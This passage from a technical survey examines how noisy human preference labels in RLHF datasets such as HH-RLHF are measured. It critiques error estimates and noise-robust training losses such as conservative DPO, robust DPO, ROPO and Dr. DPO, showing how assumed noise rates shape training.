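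How similar the responses are matters about as much. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement of about 65 percent for their least proficient contractors on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model. Agreement reached about 85 percent for the most proficient contractors on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person. Bai and colleagues saw a similar trend in the accuracy of their reward model, which fell from 74 to 70 to 67 percent as the models that produced the responses improved. Better models may therefore lower agreement even if annotators work just as carefully, because the differences between responses are smaller.

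The effect of training is harder to isolate. Correcting the Reddit figures for chance makes it possible to compare a choice among four summaries with a choice between two, at least roughly:

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Between 2019 and 2020, the researchers' agreement barely changed, while the hired annotators' agreement rose almost to the researchers' level. In 2019, an outside company managed the freelancers and needed to return labels quickly. In 2020, contractors got paid training, feedback on their choices and a shared chat room for discussing difficult cases. But screening annotators doesn't guarantee high agreement. The 16 workers Dubois and colleagues selected still matched the majority only 66 percent of the time, and InstructGPT's unscreened contractors agreed more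 often than the screened ones.

The way ties are counted can change an agreement figure more than any of this. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained staff and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent. In the remaining 25.5 percent, one group preferred a response and the other saw no difference. When both groups stated a preference, they agreed about 92 percent of the time. If both had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin for every tie, they would have disagreed on about 26 percent of the pairs.

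## Can software measure the share of wrong labels?

Software can count the labels that a model fails to predict. This count gives an error rate only if the model fails because the labels are wrong, and a model can also fail on preference data for other reasons. Automatic estimates are still appealing because many public datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves no way to calculate an agreement rate. Four research teams report figures between about 25 and 39 percent for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

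### How confident learning turns predictions into a count

The highest of these figures comes from Cleanlab, an error detector that Pan and colleagues ran on five datasets. Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method that requires each item to have its own label. The items could be single responses, each labeled "chosen" or "rejected".

1. A classifier estimates the probability of each label for items it didn't train on. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts and rotate through them until every item has a prediction.
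2. The classifier's average confidence in each label, over the items that carry it, becomes that label's threshold. Say it is 0.70 for "chosen" and 0.65 for "rejected".
3. The method assigns each item to the label whose threshold it reaches. A response labeled "chosen" to which the classifier gives a 0.80 probability of "rejected" counts as a likely error. With a probability of 0.60 it would reach neither threshold, and the method would leave it out.
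4. The counts are then scaled up to cover the items left out. If step 3 assigns 500 of 1,000 "chosen" responses to "chosen" and 100 to "rejected", the estimated error rate for that label is 100/600, or 17 percent.

In symbols, the threshold for label $j$ and the estimated error rate for label $i$ are

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x), \qquad \hat e_i = \frac{C_{ij}}{C_{ii}+C_{ij}},$$

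where $X_j$ is the set of items labeled $j$, $\hat p$ is the classifier's probability, and $C_{ij}$ is the number of items labeled $i$ that step 3 assigns to $j$.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the mislabeled items under certain conditions. As mentioned earlier, each item must have one true label, and the error rate must depend only on the class. The classifier's probabilities must also be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold. Without some condition on the predictions, they write, "one cannot disambiguate label noise from model noise".

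### What the count would be if every label were right

These conditions are reasonable for photographs, because a picture of a dog shows a dog whatever picture is next to it. But a response is "chosen" only relative to another one, so a good answer is rejected when the other answer is better.

The effect on the count is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that every label is correct and that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same range of quality. Let $u$ be the share of all responses that are worse than a given one. Its chance of being the better of the pair is then also $u$. A classifier that sees one response at a time can't improve on this prediction, even if it judges quality perfectly. Both thresholds come to 2/3, and for a response labeled "chosen",

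$$P(u \le \tfrac13) = \tfrac19, \qquad P(u \ge \tfrac23) = \tfrac59, \qquad \hat e = \frac{1/9}{1/9+5/9} = \tfrac16.$$

Confident learning would flag 11 percent of the items in step 3 and estimate an error rate of 17 percent in step 4, although no label is wrong. A weaker classifier makes the result worse. The middle row of this table assumes that quality follows a normal distribution.

| Classifier's accuracy on single responses | Flagged in step 3 | Estimated error rate in step 4 | True error rate |
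|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (judges quality perfectly) | 11% | 17% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% | 38% | 0% |
| 50% (has no useful information) | About 50% | About 50% | 0% |

### Scores and comparisons in five datasets

Pan and colleagues' results fall into two groups:

| Dataset | What the original label records | Items | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
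| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's overall score, 1 to 10 | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Choice between two Reddit comments | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The range that Pan and colleagues read as running from minor discrepancies to "severe corruption" also follows a difference in the type of dataset. All three low figures belong to datasets that score single responses, and both high figures belong to datasets of comparisons. For their experiments, Pan and colleagues split the scores into two classes at the median, and they probably did the same for Cleanlab. A classifier can often tell from one response whether it is harmful, but it has much less chance of telling whether an unseen alternative was better.

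The paper doesn't explain how comparisons became items with labels of their own, and it doesn't name the classifier that made the predictions. Its reward models were small networks trained on the internal representations of an existing reward model, and the classifier may have used the same setup. *RLTHF* puts the HH-RLHF training set at 161,000 pairs, and splitting 160,800 pairs would give the 321,600 items. Each response therefore probably became a separate item, labeled by whether the annotator had chosen it.

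If so, a classifier with an accuracy of 60 percent could have produced an estimate close to 39 percent even if every label were correct. The SHP figure is close to what a classifier with no useful information would give. This doesn't prove that the labels are good. Wrong labels also make a classifier less accurate and raise the count, so classifier error and wrong labels may well both have contributed, and we can't separate their effects from the flagged share alone.

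The low figures aren't error rates for preference labels either. The one for PKU-SafeRLHF concerns the severity of harm in one response, which is an easier judgment than which of two responses is less harmful. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and if GPT-4 consistently overrates some kind of answer, a classifier can learn the habit and flag nothing. For HelpSteer, the reported mean squared error of 0.063 and $R^2$ of 0.308 imply a variance of

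$$\frac{0.063}{1-0.308} \approx 0.091,$$

so only about 10 percent of the test labels were in the smaller class. A classifier that always guessed the larger class would have contradicted just those 10 percent. The separate thresholds are meant to correct for such imbalance, but a small flagged share is less reassuring when one answer is nearly always right.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless use the low figures to justify treating these three datasets as "reliable ground truth proxies". They also criticise other methods for assuming that error rates depend only on the class, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, but confident learning makes the same assumption.

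### Ten reward models and GPT-4

An earlier estimate for HH-RLHF used models that compare both responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models to get what they call the preference strength. It was below zero for about 25 percent of the training pairs, meaning the models on average favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

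Many other pairs had a strength near zero. In one pair, with a strength of 0.0027, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. It's hard to see how either label could be wrong.

Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved their performance. The researchers take this as confirmation that the dataset contains noise, but flipping can help even when every label is correct. Suppose that the better response is the longer one in 75 percent of pairs, that annotators always choose the better one, and that the ten original models learn only to prefer longer responses. Those models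 will contradict 25 percent of the labels, all of them correct. A new model trained only on those pairs will learn to prefer shorter responses and match 25 percent of the validation labels. If the labels are flipped before training, it will match 75 percent.

Real reward models learn more than length, so this is an extreme case. Still, the experiment shows that the weakest labels contradict the main pattern in the data. These labels could be errors or correct exceptions.

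GPT-4's labels are better evidence, because they didn't depend on the ten reward models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set and sorted the pairs by strength. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6 percent of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4 percent of pairs near zero and 16.4 percent of the 500 weakest. Many of the weakest pairs are therefore probably mislabeled, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias. But that conclusion doesn't extend to the whole 25 percent. If agreement rises steadily from 16 percent at the bottom to 54 percent near zero, GPT-4's labels would match many of the originals in between.

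Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 more directly. They had it choose between the two HH-RLHF responses four times per pair, without regard to the original label. In the training set, it picked the same response at least three times for 72,652 pairs, and in 20,938 of these (29 percent) it picked the response the annotator had rejected. It split two against two on another 2,368 pairs. Liu and colleagues describe the dataset's noise as including "wrong labels", but the 29 percent measures how often GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, and GPT-4 can be wrong even when its answers are consistent.

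### An estimate from the training objective

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, obtained a noise estimate as a by-product of training. Their method, Hölder-DPO, changes DPO's loss so that a label the model considers very improbable has almost no influence. After training, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to each recorded choice. With bars for averages over the dataset, their estimate of the share of flipped labels simplifies to

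$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{\gamma+1}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting with a default value of 2. If the model gives a probability of 1 to three-quarters of the labels and 0 to the rest, the estimate is 25 percent.

The estimate equals the flip rate only if the model has recovered the true preferences and flipped labels have probabilities close to zero. The second condition fails on close pairs, where the Bradley-Terry model gives both responses a substantial chance of being chosen. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are toss-ups, with $p = 0.5$, and the other half are clear, with $p = 1$. The estimate is then 17 percent, although nobody has made a mistake. If every pair is a toss-up and the model gives each exactly even odds, the estimate is zero, while confident learning could report about 50 percent for the same labels.

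Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate by flipping labels themselves. On pairs of generated film reviews with 40 percent of labels flipped, the estimate ranged from 24 to 44 percent depending on $\gamma$. The default gave 24 percent. Of the pairs it flagged, 93 percent really were flipped, so it found

$$\frac{0.237 \times 0.929}{0.40} \approx 55\%$$

of the flipped labels and missed the rest. The estimates were nearly perfect on a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten low-quality responses. Both tests favour the method, because most of the pairs have a clear winner. The researchers had removed review pairs with nearly equal scores.

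On the original HH-RLHF labels, the estimate was about 25 percent. It could be too high, because close pairs raise it, or too low, because the default setting missed so many flips in the film-review test. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged examples, they found that if a prompt asked for something a model ought to refuse, such as harmful information, both responses often complied. An annotator who has to choose between two bad responses may have no correct option. GPT-4 judged that removing the flagged pairs improved the models trained with several methods, but removing uninformative labels could have the same effect as removing wrong ones.

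### Why similar totals don't settle the matter

| Source | What the labels conflict with | Estimate for HH-RLHF | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | An unnamed classifier | 39% | No check reported |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 29% | Four answers per pair from GPT-4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models | About 25% | GPT-4 labels, and retraining with flipped labels |
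| Fujisawa and colleagues | A model trained with Hölder-DPO | About 25% | Reading examples, and retraining without flagged pairs |

Three of the four estimates lie between 25 and 29 percent. The simple formula for independent errors also gave 25 percent when applied to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Close pairs can raise all of these figures, so they may be similar because the same difficult pairs affect each one, and their similarity doesn't establish that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Two methods can also reach the same total while flagging different pairs. The Cleanlab figure may be higher because its classifier probably saw one response at a time.

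None of the four teams reports having people relabel the flagged pairs without seeing the original choice. In a different kind of human check, three annotators for *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) examined 50 HH-RLHF examples and found that more than 40 percent of the chosen answers were factually incorrect. With so few examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The figure also isn't a flip rate, because an incorrect answer can still be the right choice if the alternative is worse.

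A flagged share can be converted into an error rate if people relabel random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. If software flags a share $f$, and people find that a share $a$ of the flagged labels and a share $b$ of the unflagged labels are wrong, the error rate is

$$e = fa + (1-f)b.$$

With 39 percent of the labels flagged, the share of wrong labels, $e$, is about 26 percent if half of the flagged labels and a tenth of the others are wrong. If only a fifth of the flagged labels and 2 percent of the others are wrong, $e$ is about 9 percent.

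### When an estimate becomes the answer key

Some papers already treat such estimates as facts about the data. Fujisawa and colleagues write in their introduction that HH-RLHF "reportedly" contains more than 25 percent inconsistent feedback, citing three other works. They later present their own figure of 25 percent as consistent with earlier findings.

*RLTHF* goes further and uses labels reversed by a reward model as its ground truth, citing Wang and colleagues as the precedent. As evidence for the reversals, it reports that they raised DPO's win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, the gain on HH-RLHF is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be.

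*RLTHF* then uses the altered labels in place of human annotators. It reports that its method reaches 89.6 percent accuracy on HH-RLHF with only 6 percent of the human annotations, but this accuracy partly measures agreement with the reward model that changed the labels. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the same responses, it matched 74.7 percent of the altered labels. If the reversals had removed nearly all the errors, GPT-4o would have been wrong on about a quarter of the pairs.

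## How does an assumed noise rate enter a training objective?

Several methods for training on noisy preference labels need a noise rate before training starts. Conservative DPO and robust DPO put the rate into the loss, and filters use it to decide how many pairs to discard. If a developer takes the rate from a paper that measured something else, the damage depends on the method. In robust DPO, underestimating the rate only weakens the correction, but a rate that is too high can leave the loss without a minimum.

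The formulas are easier to compare in terms of a margin. For a pair whose label favours response $w$ over response $l$, let

$$m = \beta\,[g(w) - g(l)], \qquad p = \sigma(m), \qquad \ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The margin $m$ measures how strongly the model being trained favors $w$, the response labeled better, and $p$ is the implied probability that $w$ really is better. DPO's ordinary loss on the pair is $\ell(m)$. Reversing the label would change the loss to $\ell(-m)$, which equals $\ell(m) + m$.

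### Mixing in the reversed label

Conservative DPO, which *Provably Robust DPO* attributes to a 2023 note by Mitchell, trains on both versions of each label at once. For an assumed flip rate $e$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + e\,m.$$

Plain DPO can always lower its loss on a single label by raising the margin further. The extra term makes large margins costly, so the loss is lowest at $p = 1-e$, where the margin is

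$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If every label is in fact correct, assuming a flip rate of 10 percent stops the margin at 2.20, assuming 30 percent stops it at 0.85, and assuming 40 percent stops it at 0.41. These differences are larger than they look. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Liang and colleagues found best for dialogue, a margin of 2.20 lets training multiply the odds of the winner over the loser by about 3.5 billion, relative to the starting copy. A margin of 0.41 allows a factor of about 58. (Huge factors are normal here, because the probability of a whole response is a product over hundreds of words.)

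The mixed loss equals the average loss that plain DPO would have if somebody reversed a share $e$ of the labels at random, so it doesn't undo any existing flips. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and the developer correctly assumes 10 percent. On pairs with a clear winner, plain DPO would settle at $p = 0.9$, given enough labels on similar pairs. Conservative DPO would settle at $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is further from the truth. Its benefit is that it keeps the model from becoming certain based on a single label. As long as most labels on such pairs are right, the model also ranks the responses correctly at any assumed rate below 50 percent, so a misjudged rate mainly makes it overconfident or underconfident.

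Liang and colleagues object that conservative DPO tolerates noise, in the sense that the best solution is the same with and without flips, only when $e$ is exactly 50 percent. That is true, but at 50 percent the best margin is zero whatever the labels, so the model learns nothing from them. Their appendix also gives the formula with the weights swapped, with $e$ on the recorded label and $1-e$ on the reversed one. This is probably a misprint, since a model trained that way would learn to prefer the rejected responses.

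### Subtracting the reversed label

Robust DPO, the method that *Provably Robust DPO* introduces, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e} = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of flipped labels on average. If the true flip rate is also $e$, a share $1-e$ of the labels contribute this expression as it stands, and the remaining share $e$ contribute it with the sign of $m$ reversed. In the sum, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel and leave exactly $\ell(m)$, the loss on the correct label, whereas in conservative DPO they do not cancel.

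According to the error bound in *Provably Robust DPO*, cancelling errors this way takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as training on labels that are all correct. This matches the rough calculation earlier.

Conservative and robust DPO adjust the loss in opposite directions for the same assumed noise rate. At a rate of 30 percent, conservative DPO adds 0.3 to the loss for each unit of margin, whereas robust DPO subtracts 0.75. The table shows how strongly a training step pushes the model towards the labeled winner, depending on the probability $p$ that the model already gives it. A negative number means that the step pushes the model away from the labeled winner.

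| Loss and assumed rate | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative, 10% | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Conservative, 30% | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Robust, 10% | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Robust, 30% | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

A good model will often give a wrong label a low probability, as in the column for 5 percent. Robust DPO updates more strongly toward those labels than plain DPO does, and *Provably Robust DPO* acknowledges that its updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. The method works because correct labels on similar pairs produce even stronger updates in the opposite direction. How well the two kinds of update balance depends on the assumed rate.

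### When the assumed rate is too high or too low

Let $t$ be the true flip rate and $e$ the assumed one, and take a pair on which one response is certainly better. If $m$ now stands for the margin in favour of that response, the average robust loss is

$$\frac{1-t-e}{1-2e}\,\ell(m) + \frac{t-e}{1-2e}\,\ell(-m).$$

With a true rate of 10 percent and an assumed rate of 30 percent, this becomes

$$1.5\,\ell(m) - 0.5\,\ell(-m).$$

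As the margin grows, $\ell(m)$ shrinks towards zero while $\ell(-m)$ grows without limit. The total is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about −2.5 at 5 and about −5 at 10, and it keeps falling. There is no best margin, so training drives the probabilities of the two responses apart until something outside the formula, such as the end of the run, stops it. The constant $\beta$ normally helps keep the model near its starting copy, but it can't stop this because it only changes the scale on which the margin grows.

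The same thing can happen on less clear-cut pairs. Suppose that a share $q$ of the labels on a pair, or on a group of pairs that the model treats alike, favour the same response. The robust loss is then lowest at

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e},$$

provided that this is a possible probability. It reaches 1 when $q = 1-e$. If the labels agree more often than that, the loss has no minimum. An assumed rate of 30 percent therefore causes trouble wherever more than 70 percent of the labels agree. If the true flip rate is 10 percent, this happens on every pair where annotators who made no slips would choose the better response more than 75 percent of the time.

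Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels on each pair agree 100 percent of the time. A model flexible enough to memorise every label separately could then keep lowering the robust loss forever at any assumed noise rate above zero, even the correct one. *Provably Robust DPO* rules this out in its proofs by assuming the model's scores are bounded. In practice, robust DPO depends on the model treating similar pairs alike and on training stopping in time.

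The history of the published figures makes overestimates likely. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other about 27 percent of the time, which under the simplest assumptions corresponds to an error rate of 16 percent. A developer who used 27 percent as the flip rate would train on $1.24\,\ell(m) - 0.24\,\ell(-m)$, which again has no minimum.

Gao and colleagues' definition of noise leads to the same mistake because it includes the ordinary chance variation in the Bradley-Terry model. Robust DPO already allows for that variation, so its $e$ should count only flips beyond it. If annotators made no slips but had a noise rate of 25 percent by Gao and colleagues' definition, the correct $e$ would be zero. Entering 25 percent would give 1.5 times the loss on the annotator's actual choice minus 0.5 times the loss on its reverse, as in the first example.

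Assuming too low a rate has a milder effect. With a true rate of 30 percent and an assumed rate of 10 percent, the average loss is $0.75\,\ell(m) + 0.25\,\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO would minimise the same loss on correct labels with an assumed rate of 25 percent, and the best margin is 1.10. Plain DPO, which assumes no flips, would reach a margin of 0.85 on the same data. The model is less confident than it should be, but it still ranks the responses correctly. A developer who is unsure of the rate is therefore safer assuming a low one.

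The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* treat the flip rate as known, but the experiments did not rely on a cited figure. For HH-RLHF, the researchers tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent and kept 10, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then also used 10 percent for conservative DPO. This value is far below the automatic estimates of 25 to 39 percent for the same dataset, but it isn't a measurement of the flip rate. The held-out labels contain errors too, and a low setting may have done best simply because overestimates are so harmful. Liang and colleagues also tuned $e$ when they ran both methods for comparison, separately for each dataset and level of artificial noise.

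### Discarding a fixed share of the pairs

A filter turns the noise rate into a quota. In ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, training alternates with a filtering step that gives each of the $N$ pairs a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 by solving

$$\min_{v}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i = \lfloor (1-\rho)N \rfloor,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the current loss on pair $i$ and $\rho$ is the share to discard. The solution gives a weight of 0 to the pairs with the highest losses and a weight of 1 to the rest. At a setting of 20 percent, ROPO drops a fifth of the data whether 2 percent or 40 percent of the labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too much or too little, and suggest that future versions adapt it to the data.

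They chose 20 percent by tuning on data without artificial noise, and warn that a larger share would bring "a substantial risk of eliminating a considerable amount of high-quality data". They cite a borrowed noise range in support of this setting, but that range would explain it only if the pairs with the highest losses were mostly mislabeled.

A high loss means that the model gives the label a low probability, which can happen even when the annotator made no mistake. Suppose that 75 percent of annotators prefer short answers, 25 percent prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. A model that has learned these proportions has a loss of 0.29 on each majority label and 1.39 on each minority label. A filter that drops the 20 percent of labels with the highest loss removes only minority labels, so out of every 100 labels, 75 for short answers and 5 for long ones remain. Retrained on these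 labels, the model would estimate that 94 percent of annotators prefer short answers.

Filtering causes a different problem for hard pairs. Take the earlier example of a dataset where 2 percent of labels are wrong on the easy half and 38 percent on the hard half, for an average of 20 percent. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, a filter set to 20 percent removes every wrong label and nothing else. But 95 percent of the labels it removes come from the hard half, and the labels left there all favor the better response. The model then learns to predict the better response with certainty on pairs where annotators choose it only 62 percent of the time. A filter set to 30 percent also removes correct labels, all of them from the hard half, whose share of the data falls from 50 percent before filtering to 30 percent after.

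A real model's probabilities are never exactly right, so a filter also removes correct labels that conflict with the model's learned biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Liang and colleagues mention the risk of losing important prompts, such as one meant to teach a model not to discriminate by occupation. To compensate, ROPO generates three new responses to each discarded prompt and pairs each new response with each of the two original responses. It treats the original response as the winner in every pair and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. This restores the prompt but not the annotator's choice between the two original responses.

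ROPO also changes the loss, by adding a large multiple of $1-p$ to the ordinary DPO loss. Liang and colleagues prove that random flips don't change the minimum of this extra term as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so it needs no noise rate. This works because the minimum depends only on which choice the majority prefers, so the term is lowest when the model is certain of that choice, even if the true split is 60 to 40. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities".

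### Estimating the rate during training

Cao and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability while the language model trains. Their method, first called RPO and later RE-PO, calculates a probability $w$ that each label is correct and minimises $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$. This loss is conservative DPO with a separate flip rate of $1-w$ for each pair. The method alternates between estimating which labels are correct and updating the model. This procedure, which the Dawid-Skene method also uses, is called expectation-maximization.

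The procedure requires a starting value for reliability, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.9. When training begins, the model can barely distinguish better responses from worse ones, so $w$ is close to 0.9 for every label. The method therefore starts as conservative DPO with an assumed noise rate of 10 percent, although Cao and colleagues cite noise of 20 to 40 percent in their introduction.

The starting value affected the results in Cao and colleagues' experiments, even though their convergence proof holds for any start between 0 and 1. Starting at 0.9 gave a length-corrected win rate of 35.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9 and 31.4 percent. Without the correction, the differences were small and 0.75 did slightly better than 0.9. The starting value is therefore a tuned assumption about the noise rate that later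 updates don't fully replace.

Cao and colleagues' algorithm updates the reliability after every batch of data, but they describe updating it after the epoch (a full pass through the data) in their experiments. They trained for only one epoch, so the initial value may have applied throughout training. However, their results changed with the speed of the updates, which suggests that they updated it after every batch.

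Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator because their main datasets don't record who gave each label. The method therefore goes back to a single noise rate for the whole dataset. Suppose Ana is right 95 percent of the time and Ben 65 percent, and each labels half the pairs. If the model gives a labeled winner a 20 percent chance of being better, the label has an 83 percent chance of being correct if it is Ana's and a 32 percent chance if it is Ben's. With one shared reliability of 80 percent, the method would estimate a 50 percent chance in both cases.

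Xu and colleagues let the flip rate differ from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ is the flip probability that a small model estimates from features of pair $x$, such as the length of the responses. If $\varepsilon_x$ were fixed at 5 percent, the expression in brackets would be $0.9p + 0.05$, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

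This loss gives surprising labels less weight than the other two do. At a flip rate of 10 percent, when the model gives the labeled winner a probability of only 5 percent, a training step has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.95 for plain DPO and 1.08 for robust DPO. If $\varepsilon_x$ rises above 50 percent, the step pushes towards the rejected response, in effect correcting the label. An overestimated rate can still push the model towards certainty, but the loss can't fall below zero, so it doesn't decrease without limit as it does in robust DPO.

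FA-DPO has no noise rate to set, but it still has the identification problem described earlier, because flips can't be distinguished from divided preferences using the labels alone. FA-DPO separates them only by assuming that flips follow a simple formula in the chosen features. One of those features is the gap between the implied scores, which also determines $p$, so the same evidence can be attributed to either flips or divided preferences. Xu and colleagues promise results comparable to training on clean data only if the flipping model is estimated accurately.

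### Replacing the rate with another setting

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* criticises methods that rely on an explicit noise estimate and proposes Dr. DPO, which has none. Its loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,1/\beta'}\right),$$

so that each pair counts in proportion to $p_i^{1/\beta'}$. Take one label to which the model gives a probability of 90 percent and another to which it gives 10 percent. With $\beta' = 2$, the first counts 3 times as much as the second, and with $\beta' = 0.5$ it counts 81 times as much. Very large values of $\beta'$ bring back plain DPO.

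The paper describes this as preparing for the worst case, but the formula gives the most weight to the labels that the model already fits best. This weighting allows the method to tolerate flipped labels, but also tends to make it neglect minority views and hard pairs. A filter has much the same effect, except that it removes these labels instead of reducing their weight. The setting $\beta'$ controls how much the formula reduces the weight of labels that contradict the model, and the right reduction depends on how many of those labels are wrong. A developer who chooses $\beta'$ is therefore making an assumption about noise without stating a noise rate.

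Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that neither response is better. Their method spreads each label over three states. In the "clean" state it trains on the label, in the "flip" state on the reversed label, and in the "tie" state it pulls the margin towards zero. The weights of the three states are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'},$$

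where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how quickly the weights respond to the evidence, and $z$ is the pair's margin minus a running average of recent margins, divided by their standard deviation. (In this formula $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.) The developer chooses the starting weights $\pi$. Cho and colleagues regard them as weak anchors that the evidence should soon outweigh. But on a pair with an average margin, $z$ is zero and the weights are simply the ones that the developer chose.

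Subtracting the running average also builds in the assumption that some labels are flipped. Some margins will always be below average, so the method will find apparent flips even in clean data. Suppose the model agrees with every label, and the margins average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 1 then has a $z$ of −2, although the model gives its label a 73 percent chance of being right. With equal starting weights and both $\tau$ and $\tau'$ set to 1, that pair would get a flip weight of 96 percent.

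To limit the damage, the method trains with plain DPO at first and later applies corrections only in proportion to how dominant one state is. In the example, the flip state is dominant enough that the correction still applies. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the labels in a dataset, the flip state received 26.5 percent of the total weight. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong, but the researchers warn against reading the weights as "a ground-truth audit of the dataset".

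Pan and colleagues return to a quota and let software set it. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model by matching recorded labels to the model's predictions for similar responses. A match is expensive if the responses differ in meaning or the prediction contradicts the label. The method makes the cheapest matches until it has used a share $\kappa$ of the data, and leaves out the rest. Pan and colleagues set

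$$\kappa = 1 - \hat\rho,$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the noise ratio that Cleanlab reports. When they flipped labels themselves, the best quota was close to one minus the share they had flipped, which supports the rule for random errors. They also state that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones. A minority view or an unusual case may fail that test even when its label is right.

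The quota can be no more accurate than Cleanlab's estimate. On the three datasets that Pan and colleagues used to test SelectiveRM, the rule would discard few items before anyone deliberately flipped labels. On HH-RLHF it would discard 39 percent of the items, and as shown earlier, it could do so even if every label were correct.

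## Do robustness experiments test the noise that annotators produce?

Most researchers who test a method for noisy preference labels create the noise themselves. They take an existing dataset, pick a fixed share of the pairs at random, and swap the chosen and rejected responses. They then train one model with plain DPO and another with the new method, and compare how often each beats a fixed opponent. This shows how well the method works when labels are reversed at random. But people disagree most when two responses are close in quality, and they often disagree because of a taste or habit that others share, so a method can do well on this test and still handle real labels badly.

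### Which shares researchers flip

Most of the shares of wrong labels in these experiments are between 5 and 40 percent. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) tested shares of up to 75 percent, at which most labels are wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) used 10 to 40 percent to test reward models.

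| Paper | Shares flipped | How the researchers introduce the test |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 20 and 40% | Random flips are the "standard assumption" for noisy labels |
| Devanathan and colleagues | 5, 25, 50 and 75% | As a check on whether conservative DPO copes with noise |
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* | 30% and other shares | With agreement rates of 73 and 76%, and results on image classifiers |
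| Duan and colleagues | 10 to 40% | Label noise is common in practice |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 to 40%, depending on the pair | A fixed flip rate is unrealistic |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 10 to 40%, at random or by length | With a protocol from an earlier robust method, Dr. DPO |
| Cho and colleagues | 5, 10, 20 and 30% | As controlled label noise |

Liang and colleagues cite the range of 20 to 40 percent to argue that noise is common, not to explain how many labels they flipped. The range would be an odd reason for adding flips. If 20 to 40 percent of the labels were already wrong, the unaltered dataset would be the realistic test, and every added flip would take the experiment further from ordinary data.

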